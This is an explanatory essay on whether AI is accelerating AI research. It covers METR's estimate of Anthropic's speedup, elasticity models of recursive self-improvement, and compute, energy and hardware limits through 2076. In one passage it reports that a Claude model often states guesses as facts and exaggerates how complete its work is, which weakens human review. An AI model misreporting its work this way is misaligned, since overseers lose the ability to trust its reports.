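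Each step is reasonable, but together they magnify any error in the starting figure. If training compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, *a* is one half and AI caused the whole speedup, then a pace of *m* implies an uplift of (2*m* − 1)². METR's own estimates then give very different results, even before the third step:

| METR's estimate of the pace | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, compared with before | Uplift |
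|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.2 times | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 2.8 times | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 4.8 times | 23 |

For a doubled pace, removing the part of the acceleration that METR doesn't attribute to AI cuts the uplift from 9 to about 4.6. The value of *a*, which nobody has measured well for AI research, matters even more. If efficiency has to grow three times as fast, the uplift is about 5 when *a* is 0.7 and about 39 when *a* is 0.3.

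Holding *C* fixed also assumes that AI doesn't change how many experiments the same chips can run. AI can increase that number, for instance by speeding up the code that trains small test models. Some of the faster progress then comes from getting more out of the chips, and a smaller uplift to researchers is enough to explain it.

Cotra notes that the result agrees surprisingly well with the staff's own estimate of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence that either number is right. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, and a calculation that can produce anything from 1.4 to 39 could have matched almost any answer the staff gave. The inference does show that a real doubling of progress would be hard to explain if AI had made researchers only twice as productive. Whether such gains can keep producing further gains depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

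### Reasons to doubt the doubling

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic made a single jump without changing its rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with this, since scores leap at Mythos Preview and the trend otherwise looks much as it did before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests why such a jump might be temporary. Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, and later models could fall back towards the trend. The internal data available to METR count against both ideas, because later unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely and METR found that training compute had not grown faster.

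It is harder to rule out that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks it also uses to measure them, which would raise their scores more than their usefulness. This is a real concern because the assessment is strongest on well-specified tasks, where AI is also at its best. A laboratory's progress could be twice as fast on everything it can grade automatically but much less than twice as fast on research judgement. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running short of hard tasks, as METR's time-horizon suite did, so the recent scores could be too high or too low.

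The cause is also in doubt. Hiring, better data and organisational changes can all speed up a laboratory, so ruling out faster growth in training compute is not enough to show that AI was the cause. The case that it was rests on the redacted evidence and on the interviews, in which people disagreed.

The result also surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who found that forecast reasonable in the summer should now expect a higher figure, though perhaps not as high as 2. AI is very likely speeding up work at Anthropic to some degree. A doubling is a fair central guess, but a figure near 1.4 would still fit the public evidence quite well. None of this measures the speedup at OpenAI, Google or the Chinese laboratories.

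### The steps that people still control

People can set a laboratory's direction even when it works twice as fast as before. At Anthropic, they still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. These decisions may now take more of their time, because staff working with Claude generate far more ideas than the company can pursue.

One of Anthropic's tests suggests that people are still better at choosing the next research step. In the company's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, but the comparison used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that 20% holds for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to go wrong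 in about 68% of decisions for the model to match them overall.

People also still handle the central parts of training. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important of these parts. But Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

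Human control over checking code is less secure. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. Human review remains a bottleneck, so the company has a constant incentive to do less of it. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

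Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. This could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people check its work less carefully. The company could find out by planting known errors in Claude's work and counting how many its staff catch.

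## Calculating whether improvement would sustain itself

A laboratory can work twice as fast with AI and still be heading for a slowdown. Whether it slows depends on whether AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces this comparison to one number and makes a rough attempt to measure it. The number takes the place of the premise that Chalmers found missing from Good's argument.

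### The equation behind the loop

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If 1% more fertiliser brings 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration follows in four steps:

1. Start with researchers who have no AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *L* the amount of research labour, and *I* the speed at which *A* is rising. A standard model by the economist Charles Jones gives *I* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β). The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.
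2. Now let AI help. Its capability, *C*, depends on effective compute, so *C* rises with *A* even if training compute stays the same. More capable AI then raises *I*. Efficiency therefore affects its own improvement both directly and through capability.
3. Multiply the elasticities along each of these two paths, then add the results. The total elasticity is *E* = (1 − β) + (elasticity of *I* to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*). Suppose β is 0.6, 1% more efficiency adds 2% to capability, and 1% more capability adds 0.2% to the speed of improvement. Then *E* = 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.
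4. Compare *E* with 1. The percentage growth rate of efficiency is *I*/*A*, which is proportional to *A*^(*E*−1) as long as labour and computing power stay fixed.

If *E* is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero as efficiency rises. If *E* is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. If *E* is above 1, every gain raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

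Without AI's help, *E* is 1 − β, and the evidence puts it below 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found it well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. AI research has used up easy gains too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A laboratory can make each discovery only once. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve efficiency at half the former percentage rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

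Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the path through AI capability makes up the difference. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled isn't enough to show that it does, because the company's staff and computing power were also growing, and *E* describes what would happen if both stopped growing.

### A small error in *E*

If labour and computing power are fixed, *E* stays constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year, each later doubling takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before.

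| *E* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings after 15 years | Doublings after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 7 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | The same | 15 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | Runs away after 14.9 years | – |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times | Runs away after 5.3 years | – |

When *E* is 1.3, the doublings take 1 year, 0.81 years, 0.66 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 5.3 years. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, must make it inaccurate before then.

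For a forecaster, an error in *E* matters more than almost any other error. If *E* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one year, efficiency doubles about 12 times in fifty years. If the first doubling takes two years, that falls to about 9. But if the first doubling takes one year and *E* is 1.0, efficiency doubles 50 times. It would rise a few thousandfold with 12 doublings and a million billionfold with 50. Over fifteen years, the same error in *E* makes a difference of 8 doublings, which is large but still leaves a usable forecast.

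### The first calibration

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human work, AI work and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. *E* is then above 1 exactly when three factors multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research, λ/β.** When efficiency is growing steadily, this equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency in pre-training has roughly tripled each year, and so have laboratories' staff and chips, so the return is about 1.
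- **The response of capability to efficiency.** In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score. The researchers assume that doubling efficiency does the same.
- **The response of research effort to capability.** There is almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

Tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. With a return of 1, research effort must also triple for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate, so each point must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

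The actual figure is, by a rough estimate, about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If uplift has since grown from nothing to the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, it has grown by an average of 9% per point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). The estimate is rough because the fourfold figure was for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. On these numbers, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself.

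### Rerunning it with a twelvefold uplift

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their average uplift at about twelvefold. The natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, so the average since February 2025 passes the 15% threshold only if capability rose by less than about 16 points. Opus 4.8 had already gained 16 points, and the staff were rating a stronger internal model, so the average since February 2025 has probably still not reached the threshold.

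However, an average over twenty months can hide a recent change. Suppose the total gain was 22 points. If the first 16 raised uplift to fourfold and the last 6 raised it from fourfold to twelvefold, the average is 11% per point, but the last 6 points are worth 18% each. The loop would be strong enough now, even though it was too weak on average over the period. What happens next depends on the current value, which Cunningham and colleagues think has been rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

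The 18% is probably too high. The March and October figures came from different kinds of poll, so part of the tripling may come from the change of method. More importantly, uplift measures what people produce, while research effort also includes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra uses, a twelvefold uplift raises research effort only 2.3 times. The last 6 points are then worth about 6% each, and the average passes only if capability rose by less than about 5 points, which it certainly did not.

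The points themselves are also uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model a score of 162 on the company's own version of the index, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Some of that error cancels out when one model is compared with another, but the index may still be too imprecise for a test that depends on whether a gain was 15 points or 18.

### Other values for the return to research

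The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples:

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
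| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold growth, even the original 9% passes the threshold. There is a good argument for counting all stages, since much recent progress has come from post-training. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

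Other kinds of software have longer and better records. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found a return of about 0.83 in computer chess, the field with the best data. They also warn that dividing one growth rate by another, as the calibration above does, probably overstated the return in chess by a lot. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25 as typical of several fields. Tadepalli reports a 2025 estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. These figures fall on both sides of 1, and none comes from a laboratory where AI does much of the research.

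### Full automation and the money loop

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has worked on several models of what happens once AI can do all the research. Suppose efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to run AI models. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. The last two factors in the condition therefore multiply to 1, so the acceleration sustains itself if the return to research is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

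The difference between 1.2 and the chess figure of 0.83 can determine whether improvement runs away. If β is 0.5, they correspond to *E* = 1.1 and *E* = 0.9. In the example above, the higher value leads to a runaway before year 15, and the lower one to 22 doublings in 50 years. Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion.

Another paper by Davidson and colleagues (2026) adds economic feedback: better AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that are used to improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, as the 9% estimate implies, the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44.

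This would not be self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, since it needs computing power to keep growing, but it could look much the same from outside. It would also be slower, because building a factory takes longer than writing a program. Investors rather than customers currently pay for most of the laboratories' spending, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

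### Two requirements instead of one

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that measures of AI's contribution should separate capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. In a model with only one measure, enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough for improvement to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone means the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, with too few AI researchers to do them all.

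The computing power needed to run a model at a fixed standard has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting return on research is 1.07, barely above the efficiency requirement of 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons. If tasks get rarer with length in the way METR's own tasks suggest, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Excluding growth due to larger training runs, this gives a return of 3.45. That is probably too high, because METR's tasks are tidier than much research work.

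Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing the inputs at random each time from the range of published evidence. Both requirements held in 49% of the runs, and only the efficiency requirement failed in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how wide a range the author allowed for each input. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth, which is a more useful result than the overall 49%. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

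The 49% is consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the last few models added enough to research, while Tadepalli asks whether the process would eventually accelerate if present rates of improvement continued and AI took over more of the work. The loop could easily be too weak in 2026 and still accelerate in the 2030s.

### Chips for experiments

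Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test ideas. Those chips could be the tightest limit, because even a million AI researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same few experiments.

The limit is tighter if careful thought cannot replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes three cases. Suppose AI has fully replaced human researchers, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. If labour readily substitutes for experiments, *E* is 1.1. If neither can fully replace the other and the two count equally, as in Cotra's version of the formula, *E* is 0.8. If each is nearly useless without the other, *E* falls towards 0.5, because extra thinking eventually adds nothing.

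To find out which case is closest to the truth, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a firm responds by buying far more computing per employee, it can presumably use one in place of the other. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs readily replace each other, at 2.58.

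The researchers then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw calculations. Such experiments have become more expensive because the largest models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity below zero is impossible in theory, but the estimate can't be distinguished from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

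The second result is the bigger problem for anyone who expects an explosion, but it rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different later estimate, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over time could distort both.

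The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage gives only a one-time gain. For improvement to sustain itself, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large models' results from small experiments. Published evidence does not show whether it can.

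### Data and human judgement

Data could also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and better problems to practise on. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but AI systems can help write new practice problems, and in mathematics and programming they can also check the answers. AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games. Data therefore seems to be a much stronger limit in fields where a person has to judge the answers than in fields where they can be checked automatically.

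Human judgement is already a limit at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People can't safely stop reading this output because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to check important claims.

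Part of the reply is that people are building tools to monitor the agents, so that they don't have to read everything. Anthropic also describes these weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models. The rest of the reply is that the limit on research speed rises as AI takes over more tasks. With AI doing 80% of the tasks, Amdahl's law allows research to go at most five times as fast. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the limit is higher, about 62 times at Tadepalli's central value. Human judgement therefore limits the loop permanently only if the share of work that needs it stops shrinking, as it would if AI never learned to choose what to work on.

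### Improvements that need larger models

Some improvements save little computing power on small models but a great deal on large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher standard that took much longer training runs. By Tadepalli's account of the same research, efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help equally at every scale contributed only about 2.6-fold.

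This could invalidate the whole calculation, because self-sustaining acceleration means progress with computing power held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10, raising efficiency from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100. Raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless the laboratory gets more chips.

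They reply that researchers may have found improvements for large models because those were the models they were building. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as universities do now. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the record, since the leading laboratories have never had to stop growing. The risk is also smaller if chip supply keeps rising, though the acceleration would then depend on the chips.

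### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some parts of the work can't improve much further. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can make it at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit if AI speeds up only one part of training.

Limits like these could produce a growth spurt, in which *E* rises above 1 for a while and then falls back below it. In the earlier example, suppose *E* is 1.3 for the first three doublings and 0.7 after that. Efficiency then doubles about 11 times in fifteen years, compared with 7 if *E* had been 0.7 throughout, and about 17 times in fifty years, compared with 12. This isn't runaway growth, but efficiency after fifteen years is about 15 times higher than it would have been without the spurt.

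Other parts of AI development have shown no ceiling so far. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. As one component reaches its limit, researchers can move on to another, and AI may help with that one too. This is harder where testing is slow. An agent can measure a program's speed in seconds, but may need a large training run to find out whether a new network design is any good.

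### Narrow gains that do not spread

The loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI makes only ordinary progress in medicine, law or running a company. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one, and expect it to appear first in software, games and mathematics.

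Narrow gains can also fail to sustain the loop. An agent may become excellent at raising benchmark scores without getting better at discovering new ways for models to learn. The ECI might then rise by 7 points while research effort barely changed, and the 15% threshold would be further off than it appeared from the scores.

However, the boundary between narrow and broad systems is not fixed. While trying to raise a score, a narrow system could find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Such a method would help most in fields where data is scarce and there is no automatic test.

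## Extrapolating computing hardware 15 to 50 years ahead

Even if AI research can't keep speeding itself up, AI can keep improving as long as laboratories keep getting more computing power. A forecast of AI in 2041 or 2076 therefore depends partly on a forecast of hardware. People have been extrapolating progress in computer chips for sixty years, so there is a good record of how such forecasts succeed and fail.

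### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted how many components manufacturers could put on a chip at the lowest cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year and stood at about 60. Moore extended the trend ten years to predict about 65,000 components in 1975, and the most complex chips that year came close to that.

Moore then changed the forecast. He had traced the growth to larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space, and by 1975 little wasted space remained. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by around 1980. The original rate would have put 2 billion components on a chip by 1990, but the densest chips on sale that year had fewer than 10 million.

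For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by 30%, three things happen:

- The transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
- It switches about 40% faster.
- It uses half the power, so the fuller, faster chip runs no hotter than the old one.

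As manufacturers shrank transistors, they also lowered the voltage, which let designers raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, with each generation. Intel's desktop processors went from 33 million steps a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Then the voltage got so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off. Manufacturers could still shrink transistors but could no longer lower the voltage to match, so faster clocks would have overheated the chips. Extending the trend of 1990 to 2004 by another fifteen years gives about 600 billion steps a second in 2019. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 5 billion.

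Meanwhile, transistor counts kept rising. Someone who predicted in 2004 that Moore's law would continue was right about transistors, but badly wrong if they meant that ordinary programs would keep getting faster at the old rate. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when a program can do many things at once. Neural networks can, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so AI kept benefiting from better chips after many other programs had almost stopped doing so.

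Growth in raw computing capacity can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents need fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic, and chip designers have been improving all three. Forecasting how many calculations a laboratory can do in 2041 is therefore not enough to forecast how much research it will get out of them.

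### Better chips and more money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives most of the current growth rates. The figure for performance per watt is older, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 30 billion times |
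| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 140 million times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 930,000 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 400 times |
| Chip performance per watt | 1.4 times | 160 times |

Training compute grows when each dollar buys more computing power or when laboratories spend more. If spending rises 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, training compute should rise 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of that growth comes from cheaper computing and about three-quarters from higher spending.

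The improvement in chips looks fairly dependable. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over roughly nine years. But the gains come in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

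Spending has been less steady. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, well below the current 3.5-fold. Growth in new computing capacity has instead slowed, from roughly 6-fold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

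Spending on training can't outgrow the economy for long, which greatly affects forecasts of fifteen years or more. If training budgets grew only as fast as the economy from now on, at 3% a year, while hardware performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, training compute would grow about 1.53-fold a year. It would be 600 times larger after fifteen years and 2 billion times larger after fifty. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would be about 4.5 billion times larger after fifteen years, a bigger increase than fifty years would bring at the slower rate.

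### Putting an error on the forecast

Researchers can use hindcasting to measure how far such extrapolations usually miss. They pick a past date, fit a trend using only the data available by then, and compare the forecast with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They found that costs often fall exponentially, though usually much more slowly than in computing.

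Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned the results of such tests into a formula for the error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a drift: each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *t* is the forecast horizon (the number of years ahead) and *m* is the number of past years used to estimate the trend, then

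error variance = *K*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The first term is the accumulated effect of future shocks. The second arises because the forecaster has only an estimate of the average rate, and the effect of any error in that estimate grows every year. With 16 years of data, the two terms are almost equal at a horizon of 15 years. At 50 years, the second is three times as large as the first, so most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate.

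The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 5.4*K* at 15 years and 14.4*K* at 50. These figures are too low in practice, for two reasons. The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and without an allowance for this, the formula gave only about half the squared error that Farmer and Lafond found in their tests. With both corrections, the standard error is about 7.8*K* at 15 years and 20.9*K* at 50.

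Transistor prices, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with a *K* of 0.24. If that trend continued for fifteen years, transistors would be 1,800 times cheaper. One standard error is a factor of 6.5 in either direction, which gives a range of about 280 to 12,000 times. After fifty years, the central forecast is 70 billion times cheaper, and one standard error is a factor of 150. The outcome should be more than one standard error from the central forecast about a third of the time.

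AI chips don't have a long enough record for this. Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar starts in 2023, and with *m* = 3 the correction for estimating *K* divides by zero. We can instead estimate *K* roughly from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, and their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.32 for something improving as fast as AI chips. If the trend were as well established as it would be with 16 years of data, performance per dollar in 2041 would be between 30 and 5,000 times today's, again within one standard error. For 2076, the range would be 500,000 to 400 billion times today's.

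The formula has no term for a break in the trend, such as the one in clock speeds. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several breaks, so the errors they matched already include the usual effect of breaks. This is a good answer for horizons of up to 20 years, where they did most of their testing, but a poor one for 50 years. Only one of their 53 series, the price of milk in the United States, is long enough to test a forecast that far ahead.

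They also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. Forecasters can't do this because they don't know in advance which technologies will stall. Even among the other 53, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Both points suggest giving the lower half of the range more weight than the formula does.

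A slowdown in spending could also slow improvement in the chips themselves. The general form of Moore's law predicts progress from the passage of time, while Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, predicts it from production experience. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the two were hard to tell apart because production nearly always grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did as well.

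Which law holds could matter a great deal for AI chips, because their production can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If Wright's law accounted for all of the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, and growth in cumulative production dropped to 10% a year, the gain would fall to only about 4% a year. This is an extreme case, since AI chips also benefit from what manufacturers learn by making chips for phones and ordinary computers. But the estimate of 600-fold growth on a flat budget share may be too high, because it assumed that chips would improve at the same rate whatever people spent.

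### Where the line has to bend

In 2024 Epoch AI recommended 4- to 5-fold growth a year as a starting point for forecasts of training compute, before any allowance for bottlenecks. Growth of 4.5-fold a year for fifty years would multiply today's training compute by about 5 × 10^32. The result is also very sensitive to the rate. Epoch AI's recent figure is 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and the two ends of that interval give results that differ by a factor of 440 after fifteen years and 600 million after fifty.

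This can't happen, because the training runs would need too much energy. The largest run on that Epoch AI list, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Multiplying by 6 billion gives 3 × 10^36 for 2041. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most 1.4 × 10^12 calculations per joule, so a year-long run of that size on H100s would use about 40% as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if chips become 40% more efficient every year until then, the run would need about 130 times the world's present electricity supply. If the trend continued to 2076, a year-long run would need the output of more than 600,000 suns, even with fifty years of these efficiency gains.

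So the line bends before 2041, and several limits could bend it.

Training compute is growing partly because training runs get about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, runs would last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely under present conditions. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would drop from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless laboratories add chips faster to compensate.

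**The supply of chips.** The largest training runs are growing 5-fold a year and the supply of computing power about 2.5-fold, so the share that one run takes is doubling every year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI chips today, at these rates the largest run would need all of them in less than seven years. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading laboratories can outgrow the supply for a while by outbidding other users. After that, their training runs can grow only as fast as chip production. According to an analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Manufacturers can build more factories for both, so these shortages seem more likely to delay growth by a few years than to end it.

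Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, AI would take a tenth of world output, now roughly $120 trillion a year, in about five years and all of it in about ten. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

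Money doesn't seem to be the limit this year, though. Epoch AI concluded in its study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year. AI could also delay the limit by making the economy grow faster. But even if the economy grew 30% a year, ten times the usual rate, it would be only about 50 times larger in fifteen years, while training costs would be 140 million times higher if they kept growing at their present rate.

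**Electricity.** AI chips and their data centres draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. Computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, so power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, demand would rise from 30 gigawatts to the world's entire electricity supply in about eight years. For the next few years, companies can overcome power shortages by spending more. They can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

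Residents object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise, and they can often block a particular site. The developer can usually build somewhere else, so a single refusal delays construction more than it reduces total capacity. But if a company's capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, a one-year delay leaves it with 40% of the capacity it would have had. If refusals spread until whole states or countries restrict construction, the effect is closer to that of a chip shortage, and more spending won't necessarily fix it. Local opposition is the hardest of the limits to forecast, because it depends on elections and on whether people near the sites see any benefit.

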